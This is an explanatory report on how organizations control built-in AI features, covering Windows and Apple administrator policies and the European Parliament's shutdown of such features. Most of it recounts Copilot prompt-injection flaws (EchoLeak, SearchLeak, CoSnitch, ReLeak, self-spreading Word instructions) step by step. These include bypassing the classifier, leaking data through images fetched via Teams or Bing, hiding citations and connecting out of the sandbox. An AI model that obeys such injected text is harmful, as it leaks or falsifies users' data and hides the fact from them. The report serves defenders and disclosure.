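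To contain agents that go wrong, Microsoft has since developed Execution Containers, which became generally available in October 2026. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft wrote in a post reproduced in *Microsoft Execution Containers*. In its example, a coding agent may read a live server's settings but can't change them, even if the model selects that as the quickest way to finish the job. Like the exit blocks in Copilot, these limits hold even if an injection succeeds. They can't stop an agent from misusing the access it has, however, so the developer or administrator still has to choose the list carefully.

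Microsoft released the first administrator policies for agents as a preview in November 2025, as part of the plans set out in its *Ignite 2025* (2025). The table lists the default settings of the main Windows features and whether a firm with the Pro edition can control them. The information comes from Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI*, a reference for administrators, and from the documents on Recall and agents.

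| Feature | Default | Can an administrator block it on Windows Pro? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Removed from managed computers; elsewhere, the user has to opt in | Yes |
| Click to Do, which analyzes the screen when the user asks | On | Yes |
| Agent in the Settings app | On | No |
| Agent workspaces | Off until someone with administrator rights turns on the setting | Not by policy |
| Agent connectors, which link agents to files and programs | The user decides | No |

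The Settings agent, which came with the 2026 version of Windows 11, finds and changes settings for people who describe what they want in ordinary words. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, complains that users of the Home and Pro editions can't disable it, even by editing the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. They can't block connectors completely either, although an agent still needs explicit permission to change files. Miranda adds that some of the policies were still in test versions, so Microsoft could yet extend them to Pro. It should do so, because a small firm has fewer people to deal with a misbehaving agent and the off switch costs Microsoft very little to provide.

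### The European Parliament's email

On February 16, 2026, the European Parliament told its members and their staff, in an email seen by Politico, that it had disabled built-in AI features on their work devices. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* quotes the support desk's explanation that some features sent data off the device by using cloud services for tasks that "could be handled locally". The desk was still assessing how much data the service providers received and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew.

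The objection in the email was to sending data off the device unnecessarily and not knowing how much was sent, rather than to AI that runs on the device. The Parliament was acting on the advice of its own cybersecurity and data protection teams, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*. If these specialists couldn't establish what data left a tablet, the bookkeeper at the building firm has little chance of doing so. EU institutions also had a recent reason to be careful, since the EU's data protection supervisor had ruled in 2024 that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules.

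The Parliament did not name the features or the makers of the devices. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists the types of feature involved as writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries. It says the measure applied to tablets and smartphones, while Computing includes laptops. Email, calendars and other everyday apps kept working. The press service said it withheld the details because security matters are sensitive. That is understandable, but without the details another public body can't copy the Parliament's settings, and the companies concerned can't easily reply in public.

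Nobody had reported any actual harm. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, calls the decision precautionary. The case differs from Recall, where researchers had shown a specific flaw.

Members also use their own phones for work, and the Parliament could only advise them on those. Spotmedia's *European Parliament blocks AI functions on official devices used by MEPs* reports that the email told them to keep work emails, documents and internal information away from AI functions that analyze content, and to be careful about giving outside AI apps broad access to data.

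The Parliament meant the measure to last until its IT department had finished the assessment, and the February reports gave no date for that. It is unclear whether the Parliament has restored any features since. Because it never published a list of what it turned off, it could turn features back on without anyone outside noticing.

### How to turn off Apple Intelligence

An organization usually turns such features off with device management. An administrator enrolls each phone or computer in a management service and chooses restrictions. The service sends these restrictions to the device, and the operating system enforces them. The Parliament hasn't said what equipment it uses, but Apple documents its restrictions in enough detail to show how this works.

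Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in iPhones, iPads and Macs. From version 26.4 of its operating systems, an administrator can use Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* to separately block writing tools, image generation, summaries in Mail and Safari, suggested email replies and transcription in Notes. Two further settings keep dictation and translation on the device. Apple's sample configuration also blocks the Apple Intelligence Report, which shows users the requests their device has sent to Apple's servers. An administrator who shares the Parliament's concern about unknown data flows would do better to leave the report available.

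Apple doesn't offer administrators a single setting based on the Parliament's distinction between local and cloud processing. In June 2026, an administrator asked in the Apple developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management* whether organizations could allow only the features that stay on the device. A product manager replied that Apple had no such option, but that administrators could turn off individual features that might use Private Cloud Compute (Apple's servers for AI requests) or an outside service such as ChatGPT.

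Administrators therefore have to find out which features send data away. *From smart to smarter*, a post in the user community of Jamf, which makes management software for Apple devices, reports that Writing Tools proofread and rewrote text on the device but used Apple's servers to summarize it or turn it into lists and tables. The restriction on Writing Tools blocked all of these functions but not the summaries in Mail and Safari. An administrator who relied on it to keep data on the device would have lost proofreading, which already ran there, and left the email summaries on. Apple's newer settings fix that particular problem with separate switches for those summaries.

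Organizations differ on whether AI features may process data outside the device. The security guide for macOS 15 reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must disable Apple Intelligence Writing Tools* (2024) requires administrators to disable features that do so, because of the risk of data loss. According to UT Austin's *Apple Intelligence*, the University of Texas at Austin decided, after its security office had consulted the university's lawyers, to lift its general block and allow requests handled on the device or on Apple's servers. It still blocks outside AI services, and individual departments can add stricter settings. The university is asking its staff to trust Apple's servers, while the Parliament, as far as one can tell from its email, was not yet prepared to trust its providers in this way.

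### Where the restrictions stop

Apple limits these settings to supervised devices, which an organization controls extensively, normally because it owns them. They don't work under user enrollment, Apple's lighter management for personal phones. If the clerk reads work email on her own iPhone, her employer can ask her to turn off summaries but can't do it for her. The employer could, however, block all personal phones from the mailbox. Even a partial block is hard with Recall, because Microsoft says it currently has no built-in access rule for Recall on unmanaged computers.

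New features can be hard to control even on devices the organization owns. When Apple presented a new version of Siri in June 2026, the product manager on the forum promised that additional controls for it would come in later test versions. An administrator who wants to decide on the feature before staff see it has to delay the update, along with any security fixes in it, or hope that the controls arrive before the feature does.

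Old restrictions can also stop working when the product changes. A November 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* marks the TurnOffWindowsCopilot policy as deprecated and notes that it does not apply to the new Copilot experience, which administrators who set it in 2023 may not realize. The policy for removing the newer app uninstalls it only once, and users can install it again, as Petri's *New Windows 11 Policy to Let Admins Remove Microsoft Copilot Automatically* explains. On Apple devices, the restriction on ChatGPT and similar services moved to a new format with version 26.4. Relution's *External Intelligence Settings* notes that devices that don't support this format never receive it, so an administrator with a mixture of old and new phones has to maintain the restriction in both formats.

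Microsoft holds back some new Windows features on work computers until an administrator accepts them. But the policy described in Microsoft's *Enterprise feature control in Windows 11* turns on all of these features at once, so a firm that wants one also gets the others, except any that have their own switches.

Administrators can't always turn off a new feature with a single switch, and the switches that do exist can confuse users. In macOS 15, administrators had no single setting to turn off Apple Intelligence, so they had to block its features one by one. *Executive Summary*, tonyyo11's guide to managing that version, notes that users could still see the main Apple Intelligence switch and turn it on. The computer then appeared to have the assistant, although the blocked functions didn't work, and an employee could easily misunderstand what her employer allows.

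### Is it better to switch everything off?

Disabling a feature is the one protection an organization can apply without understanding how the feature works. If the assistant can't read an email, instructions hidden in the email can't affect it, and it sends no text to a server to be summarized. The organization doesn't need to wait for the platform to fix a flaw or publish how its data flows. A parliament that handles confidential papers and doesn't know where the data goes can reasonably turn the features off first and ask questions afterwards.

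Staff lose some convenience, and how much depends on their work. Someone who gets two hundred emails a day will miss summaries more than someone who gets ten. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes recommended settings, says in a benchmark (Tenable's *CIS Apple iOS 18 v1.1.0 L1 End User Owned AirWatch*) that people without Writing Tools would have to do that work by hand, but it still considers disabling them "rational and proactive". The loss could be greater for an employee with dyslexia who relies on a proofreading tool, and if the tool runs on the device, the employer gains little by taking it away.

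The usual argument against a ban is that people will use other AI tools instead. The same organization's benchmark on ChatGPT-type extensions, in Tenable's *2.9.1 Ensure External Intelligence Extensions Is Disabled*, predicts that users who lose them will need separate AI providers for some tasks. Computing mentions studies in which employees frequently pasted internal documents and code into AI tools, sometimes against company policy. Fichter heard stories of members of the Swiss parliament doing much the same.

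This is good evidence that people want the tools and will take risks to use them. It is weaker evidence that bans push people to unapproved tools, because the Swiss members had no rule against chatbots. A proper test would compare how often the same people used unapproved tools before and after their employer disabled the built-in ones. That comparison seems to be missing from the debate, though the European Parliament would have been a good place to make it.

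A ban may reduce the amount of data that leaves an organization even if it pushes some people towards ChatGPT. A built-in assistant that summarizes every incoming message can process thousands of emails a month without anyone thinking about it, while a person has to choose each contract she pastes into a chatbot. But she may choose the most sensitive one because it is long and difficult. Which effect is larger will vary between organizations, and an employer can get some idea of its own situation by asking staff what they use and checking which AI sites its network connects to.

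Blocking features works better when staff have something to use instead. The Texas approach leaves them most of the built-in tools, and the Swiss parliament is trying an assistant of its own. The European Parliament told members to be careful with outside apps, but a member with an hour to read a ninety-page report will still look for help. If she uploads the report to a chatbot, the IT department can say that it warned her, but that probably won't satisfy the people named in the report.

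## Emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

In early 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single outside email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. By contrast, nobody had reported any harm from the built-in AI features that the European Parliament turned off a year later, in February 2026.

EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company that Cato Networks bought later that year, reported the flaw to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft had started repairs by April and finished them in May. The public learned of the flaw on June 11.

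### How the email got past four defenses

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the researchers' side. If the stranger had sent such an email to the clerk at the building firm, it could have sat unread in her inbox until she asked Copilot a question and the search picked it out as relevant. "Zero-click" means that she doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent, though she does have to use Copilot. To make the search more likely to pick the email, Ravia's team made it long and covered many subjects staff ask about, such as leave and training new employees.

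Microsoft's first defense was a classifier, a program that looks for injected instructions before the text reaches the model. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human reader and never mentioning AI. Business email is full of requests, so a classifier that blocked all of them would be useless. Ravia considers such an email hard but not impossible to detect, and notes that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train a classifier on.

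The model's prompt now contained both the attacker's instructions and the clerk's private material. The attacker asked for the most sensitive item in the prompt, which could come from earlier in the chat or from a file Copilot had just found for her. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which outside text makes the model use inside data without the user's consent. The term is useful because it describes something a defense could check even when an email's wording looks innocent, though Willison (2025) considered the problem the familiar weakness behind all prompt injection and saw no need for a new term.

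Copilot's second defense removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. That gave the attacker a working link, but the clerk would still have had to click it. The team then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically.

The third defense was a list of addresses from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, so the team looked for one that would fetch content from elsewhere on request. A SharePoint service did this only if the clerk had first accepted an invitation from the attacker, but a Teams service did it without one. The clerk's browser would request the image from Teams, and Teams would request it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen text.

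Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer. The email included an instruction not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations. The clerk would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers. Any data stolen this way would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft was presumably better placed than any customer to look for traces of theft.

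### Who could have stopped it

Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". The steps of the attack mostly support this, although the firm had some influence over how much data an attacker could get.

The email first had to reach the clerk's inbox. The firm could do little to prevent that, because builders have to accept mail from strangers, and this message contained no malware for a spam filter to catch.

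Next, Copilot had to include the email in its search. Microsoft had decided to search outside mail together with internal mail, and by April 2025 it was planning to let customers change that. Ferreira, in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)*, reproduces a roadmap entry from April 15 promising administrators control over which emails Copilot could summarize, with a preview in May and a release in June. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's fixes included such options. But itelio's *Microsoft Purview* dates the rollout of the DLP rule against outside email to June through August 2026, and the rule is off by default until an administrator turns it on. If Ravia is right about the settings available at the time, the bookkeeper had no such control while EchoLeak was unpatched.

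Only Microsoft controlled the classifier. Administrators can let staff turn off Copilot Chat's filter for harmful content during a conversation, which would help a law firm with a violent case. Microsoft keeps the injection defense on even then, so the bookkeeper can't weaken it by accident.

The firm had the most influence over the private data, because it set the permissions that limit Copilot's searches. It could also have labeled its most confidential documents and written a DLP rule to keep Copilot away from them. These measures limit the damage but don't prevent the attack, because the clerk's own mailbox still contains customers' addresses and bank details. They also help least when the target is a director, who has access to far more data than a clerk. Office 365 for IT Pros singles out executives for this reason.

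Microsoft also controlled the whole route by which the data would have left, since it wrote the link filter, chose the allowed addresses and ran the Teams service. The firm's own firewall would have done little to stop the leak, because the clerk's computer would have contacted only Teams, which she needs for work.

Microsoft was therefore able to fix the flaw for every customer at once. A firm that had built its own assistant would have had to learn about the flaw, understand it and write the fix itself. This is an advantage of a bundled assistant, especially for a firm with no security staff.

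The disadvantage is that Microsoft and the researchers knew about EchoLeak for about four months before customers did, so the firm had no say during that time. Publishing the details while the flaw was open would have been reckless, but a firm with very sensitive files might have turned Copilot off for its directors if it had known about the flaw.

### One click: SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In June 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's mail and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, as links to search pages often do, and Copilot treated the query as a command. A victim who clicked the link would briefly see Copilot "thinking" while it searched her mailbox.

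The data again left through an image. Microsoft had a filter to make images in answers harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already loaded the image. Bing replaced Teams as the service that passed the data on. In Taler's demonstration, the stolen item was the subject line of an email, where many services put sign-in codes.

Bing was already on the list of allowed addresses that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone could have asked which other services on the list would fetch content for a stranger. This way in was also already known, because Microsoft (2026) had warned in February 2026 that links could carry ready-made prompts for Copilot, ChatGPT and other assistants.

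The new rule against outside email would not have prevented SearchLeak, because the attacker's instructions were in the link, which could have been sent by WhatsApp instead. Varonis advises users to inspect links before clicking, but this one led to a genuine Microsoft address, which is what most security training teaches people to look for.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the US vulnerability database scored it at 7.5 because it assumed no click was needed. Customers had nothing to install. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft repaired its servers in early June, before the disclosure on June 15. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft had reserved the flaw's catalogue number on April 30, so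 it probably knew of the flaw for at least a month before repairing its servers. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists the flaw as not exploited.

Varonis had reported another flaw, CoSnitch, in December 2025, but Microsoft did not fix it until August 18, 2026. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how one click on a link could start a prompt that made Copilot read the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail or OneDrive, and send the data out by opening a web address that contained it. A second attack used a web page with hidden instructions. If the victim asked Copilot to summarize the page, the instructions went into Copilot's memory and stayed there until she deleted them, even if she changed her password.

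The researchers found the way in by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Copilot gave a technical explanation with each refusal, and one explanation included a setting that Microsoft had not documented.

Although the flaw was in a consumer product, it could have exposed an employer's files if an employee had connected her personal Copilot to an account containing them. The employer would have had no logs to examine afterwards. Microsoft required no action from customers, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

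### Instructions that copy themselves between Word documents

On July 28, 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a Copilot flaw that involved altered documents, not stolen data. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an employee who is writing a financial report and gives Copilot in Word a market analysis from a website as source material. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the figures in her report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses her report as a source for another one, Copilot does the same to the new report, without the original analysis.

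In his test, hidden instructions made Copilot halve the financial figures. They were in small white letters on a white background, but Copilot removed the formatting before processing the text, so it read them like the rest. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that the employee does not have to attach the document herself, because Copilot may find it while searching her cloud storage. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* says that merely opening or sharing a document was not shown to trigger the instructions, and that there was no public evidence of real attacks.

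Måløy reported the problem on March 6. On April 3, Microsoft released a new editing feature that stopped his original wording from working. On April 9, he confirmed this and found another that did. Microsoft then asked him to delay publication until mid-July. On July 14, it upgraded the model behind Copilot in Word to GPT-5.5, and a day later Måløy repeated the attack using the newer GPT-5.6.

After 144 days, he published a description without the exact wording. He argued that organizations couldn't take precautions against a risk they hadn't heard of, and that keeping quiet didn't protect them. He faced a harder choice than the EchoLeak researchers, who could wait for a fix. His decision seems right, because customers could at least check outside documents before giving them to Copilot and review the results before sharing them, though no step they could take would fully solve the problem.

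Måløy had also found a flaw in Outlook, CVE-2026-55145. Hidden instructions in outside emails could change meeting times in a daily summary or put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Customers get the full benefit of Microsoft's fix only if an administrator turns on a feature that tags messages from external senders. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145* explains that the tag lets the company's protections isolate outside text before Copilot receives it. Administrators turn the feature on through PowerShell, a tool for typing commands, which the bookkeeper at the building firm may never have used.

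If a customer's data leaked by this route today, the firm couldn't just say that Microsoft controls the defenses. Microsoft could also be asked why it leaves such an important protection off by default when it turns on so many Copilot features automatically.

### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs, which had found EchoLeak under an earlier name, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an unread email and an ordinary question to Copilot, and Microsoft's classifier stopped none of them. The researchers got data out by using abilities Copilot had gained since EchoLeak.

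The first attack used an image that Bing fetched, much like SearchLeak, but did not require a click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in early June, so either the fix closed only part of the route through Bing or the researchers found another way into it.

In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen text in it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Microsoft's servers processed the saved file in the background and followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.

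The third attack used Copilot's ability to write and run small programs. Copilot runs them in a sandbox, a sealed environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, had no network connection. The researchers managed to connect from inside it and sent data directly to an outside server. An administrator who had read the documentation before approving Copilot would have relied on a false statement, and could hardly have found this out without attacking the product herself. Microsoft first scored the flaw at 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6. Customers can give the same ability to agents they build, but the researchers have not confirmed whether those agents also had the flaw.

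Cato reported the three attacks between July 29 and August 20. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates the repairs to September 17 for the sandbox, November 11 for the files and November 15 for the images. Microsoft again made the repairs on its own servers, and Cato knew of no real thefts.

The table compares the attacks. For ReLeak, the time to fix is a range because the exact date of each report is unclear.

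| Attack | Product | Entry point | What the user has to do | Exit route | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | Ask Copilot a question | Image fetched through Teams | About 4 months |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search | Link to a Microsoft site | Click once | Image fetched through Bing | Probably at least a month |
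| Word documents | Copilot in Word | Hidden text in a document | Write or edit with Copilot | None; the text spreads to new documents | No full fix after 144 days |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Link | Click once | Web address that Copilot opens | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | Ask Copilot a question | Image fetched through Bing | 87 to 109 days |
| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | Ask Copilot a question | Link in a file that Microsoft's servers process | 83 to 105 days |
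| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | Ask Copilot a question | Program that connects to an outside server | 28 to 50 days |

Taking three months to repair a flaw is becoming riskier, because someone else is increasingly likely to find it in that time. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, and criminals can do the same.

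### Microsoft's layers and the researchers' complaint

Microsoft uses several defenses in sequence, so an attack that gets past one may fail at another. An email filter looks for injections before a message reaches the mailbox. The tag for external senders lets Microsoft isolate outside text, and the classifier checks what goes to the model. Further filters remove dangerous links and images from the answer, and the list of allowed addresses restricts what the browser can load.

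A large company may have more of these layers than a small one that uses the same assistant. Even customers whose subscriptions include the email filter had to wait for it. Microsoft planned its general release for early September 2026 (*MC1422060*) and later moved it to early October (Microsoft, 2026). If the building firm has neither the filter nor the tag, it has only the classifier, which the researchers have repeatedly bypassed, and the controls on how data can leave.

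Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal, say "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think Microsoft's own protection isn't enough. Microsoft can reply that it fixed every EchoLeak and ReLeak flaw before publication and that there are no known victims.

The complaint is fair about the exits, the routes by which data leaves Copilot. Microsoft owns Bing, Copilot and the list of allowed addresses, and it can stop Bing from passing text to strangers without solving a hard problem in AI. Bing was the exit in June and again in the attacks that Cato reported over the summer. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another exit, a preview of web pages that Copilot had written, where Microsoft had blocked ordinary images but not everything else that a browser loads automatically. Before releasing a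 new Copilot ability, Microsoft could check whether an attacker could use it to send data out, since customers have no way to check this themselves.

Microsoft is harder to blame for failing to stop the injections, because other companies have the same problem. Researchers have also used hidden text to trick Google's Gemini and browser assistants.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects developers to reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it, and Måløy reaches a similar conclusion from his work on Word. According to iTnews, Måløy argues that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. A separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects, and an attacker could try to trick it too.

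Detectors are more useful as one layer of defense than that argument suggests, though it is right about them as the only defense. A detector that has no access to the clerk's files can't leak them. If an attacker fools it, the email gets through, as it would have without the detector. Microsoft therefore loses little by running one, as long as the rest of Copilot doesn't depend on it.

How well a defense works also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. A developer who tests it only against a list of known attacks may get an excellent score. Microsoft would have in April if it had tested Måløy's original wording, but Måløy only had to reword the attack. Attackers in the public competition by Dziemian and colleagues could also keep trying, and no model withstood all of them. Måløy's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that upgrading to a better model may not stop a determined person for long.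 Microsoft could at least run agents like Cato's against each version of Copilot before releasing it.

Since some attacks will succeed, several proposals aim to limit what a tricked model can do. Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text, which still depends on the model following the marks. They also propose access controls based on where information came from, which ordinary software can enforce whatever the model does. For example, once a stranger's email was in the prompt, the software could block Copilot from loading any outside image or running a program with a network connection. The email might still spoil the clerk's answer, but it would be much harder to use it to send her data anywhere.

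A stricter rule would interfere more with the clerk's work. She would hardly notice if Copilot stopped showing outside images. But if it stopped using internal files whenever the prompt included an outside email, she couldn't ask it to compare a supplier's offer with last year's contract, which is the sort of work the firm might want it for. Microsoft could let customers choose between the two rules, with the milder one on by default.

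Neither version would help against Måløy's altered report, because the wrong figures stay inside the company, in a document that a trusted colleague wrote. Someone who knows the correct figures has to notice the error.

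## The Copilot fault that ignored confidentiality labels

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarized confidential emails that organizations had configured it not to process. Customers had set the rule correctly, but Microsoft's software failed to apply it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Unlike EchoLeak, it did not require an attacker.

Customers first reported the fault on January 21, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft posted an advisory for administrators thirteen days later, on February 3. It found a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem, according to a log of Microsoft's alerts cited in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. A week later, Microsoft added that the issue dated from January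 21. The Stack said it was unclear whether that was the day the software broke or the day customers first complained.

The public learned of the fault about two weeks after the advisory, when the news site BleepingComputer reported it. The Stack suggests that few people had noticed because Microsoft described it in bland terms, as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". On February 19, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix's rollout and expected to finish by its next update on February 24. It also told the press that it had deployed a correction to enterprise customers worldwide.

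### How a label is meant to stop the assistant

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on an email or document. It can add a footer or encrypt the content, but it doesn't necessarily keep Copilot away. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators to check whether it does before they tell their lawyers that Copilot can't read a confidential library. The organization has to connect the label to a restriction, which it can do in two main ways.

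One is encryption. A label that encrypts content also records what each person may do with it, and Microsoft says Copilot returns the content only to someone who has the right to both view and extract it. A hospital can therefore let staff read a document without letting Copilot quote it to them. This would probably not have helped in February, because the fault concerned emails that users had written themselves, and people normally keep all rights to the encrypted emails they write.

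The other way, the one that failed, is a DLP rule. The administrator applies the rule to Copilot, selects one or more labels, and blocks Copilot from processing anything that carries them. Copilot may still list a labeled email among its sources, but it is not supposed to open the email or use its text. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested this after the fix with a labeled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents.

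Even when a rule works, Microsoft says it covers only emails sent since the start of 2025 and does not cover calendar invitations or the contents of files that a user uploads into the chat. Email protection was also fairly new. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio put its general release between late August and late September 2025, about four months before the first reports of the fault. Microsoft automatically extended existing rules to email, so some organizations received the protection without asking for it.

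Microsoft said in its advisory that an error let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidentiality labels. Other folders seemed to be unaffected, which suggests that the fault lay in the ordinary software that selects text for the model. The model itself probably had no role in applying the labels, so replacing it with one that follows instructions more reliably would have made no difference.

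Labeled emails normally go to Sent Items once they are sent, so that folder is an obvious one to test before release. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. It also mentioned the argument that drafts matter less because nobody else has seen them. That seems doubtful, since a draft may contain something its author decided not to send.

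### Information people could already see

Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies remained intact, but admitted that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

The statement about access is probably true, because Copilot searches with the user's own permissions and Microsoft said the user had written the emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that threads in Sent Items presumably include incoming messages, so Copilot may also have summarized other people's words, though the user would normally have received those messages.

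Permissions control who can open an email, and a DLP rule for Copilot was never meant to do that. The rule matters only for people who can already read the content, so Microsoft's reply would be just as true if the rule had never worked for anyone.

One reason organizations keep Copilot away from text that its users are allowed to read is legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court proceedings. Suppose a hospital's lawyer asks Copilot to summarize her week, and the answer includes her frank opinion of a negligence claim. Copilot stores the answer in her mailbox, and the hospital's legal team has to find it there if the other side demands documents. The privilege probably survives as long as only she reads the summary, but she might paste it into a report for a wider group. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) passes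 on a related warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot consulted certain files, an opponent could demand those files as possibly relevant.

Hospitals also use labels for patient data. The English health service's *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) tells staff that Copilot can access everything they may view except documents labeled "Official Sensitive". Staff who read this will reasonably expect the label to keep Copilot out of a document. UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails* reports that a notice about the fault appeared on a dashboard for NHS staff, and that the NHS said no patient information had been exposed. Even if no unauthorized person saw patient information, Copilot could still have processed emails that staff had labeled to prevent it from doing so.

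A label can also limit how software processes a text, regardless of who sees the result. If a hospital promised study participants that no AI system would process their answers, a Copilot summary of the lead researcher's emails containing those answers would break that promise, even if only she saw it. Microsoft offers labels for this purpose. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) describes a label setting that blocks all content analysis of a file in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

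### A hospital that had set the rule correctly

Imagine a hospital in Ireland that labels emails about patients "Confidential" and has a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from using them. In late January, a consultant sends a colleague a labeled email about a patient's psychiatric history. A few days later she asks Copilot what she still has to do that week, and the answer mentions the patient.

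She has little reason to report this, because the answer is correct and she wrote the email herself. Copilot now displays a standard message when a rule restricts its answer (Microsoft notice MC1441773), and *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that organizations can add a link to their own policy. Both changes came after the fault and might help a user notice that a familiar warning is missing, though people notice a warning more easily than its absence. The administrator has the same difficulty, because an alert about a blocked email can't appear if the software doesn't block it. Business of Tech (2026) reports that no security tool flagged the fault.

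The hospital's first good chance to learn of the problem is therefore the advisory of February 3. An administrator might well take its words "improperly summarizing" to mean that Copilot was writing poor summaries. If she understands what has happened, she can search the audit log for emails labeled "Confidential" that Copilot read without a block. Microsoft says each record identifies the emails and files Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels and any policy that blocked access. The log does not contain the conversation, but the hospital can search the consultant's mailbox for the prompt and the answer.

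She should do this soon, because the standard retention is 180 days. A search on February 3 reaches back to early August 2025, before the general release of the email protection. By April, the log for that first month would be gone, and she could no longer check whether the fault began before the date Microsoft gave.

The hospital also has to trust Microsoft's audit log, because it has no independent record to compare with it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reported that, until August 2025, a user could get Copilot to summarize a file without the audit record naming the file. Microsoft fixed that gap before the label fault.

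### Was it a personal data breach?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure of it or access to it. The hospital could argue that none of this happened, because the consultant was allowed to read her own email and Microsoft already stored it for the hospital.

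The case for calling the fault a breach rests on a broader reading of the term. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's regulators, says in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that unauthorized or unlawful processing may include any processing that violates the GDPR. It also counts internal processing that breaches security principles as a security incident. The hospital had used its DLP rule to tell Microsoft not to process these emails with Copilot, but Microsoft processed them anyway. The EDPB's examples of breaches include a processor's coding error, but that error affected the controls on what each user could see, so the comparison is limited.

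A regulator could reasonably decide either way. The hospital would be wise to treat the fault as a breach in its own records and then consider the risk to patients. If only the consultant saw the summary, harm to the patient is unlikely. The risk is greater if she copied it into a document for people who were not supposed to know the patient's history. The EDPB lists the loss of confidentiality of data protected by professional secrecy among the harms a breach can cause.

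Article 33 of the GDPR divides the duty to report between the two parties:

- The processor, here Microsoft, must notify the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach.
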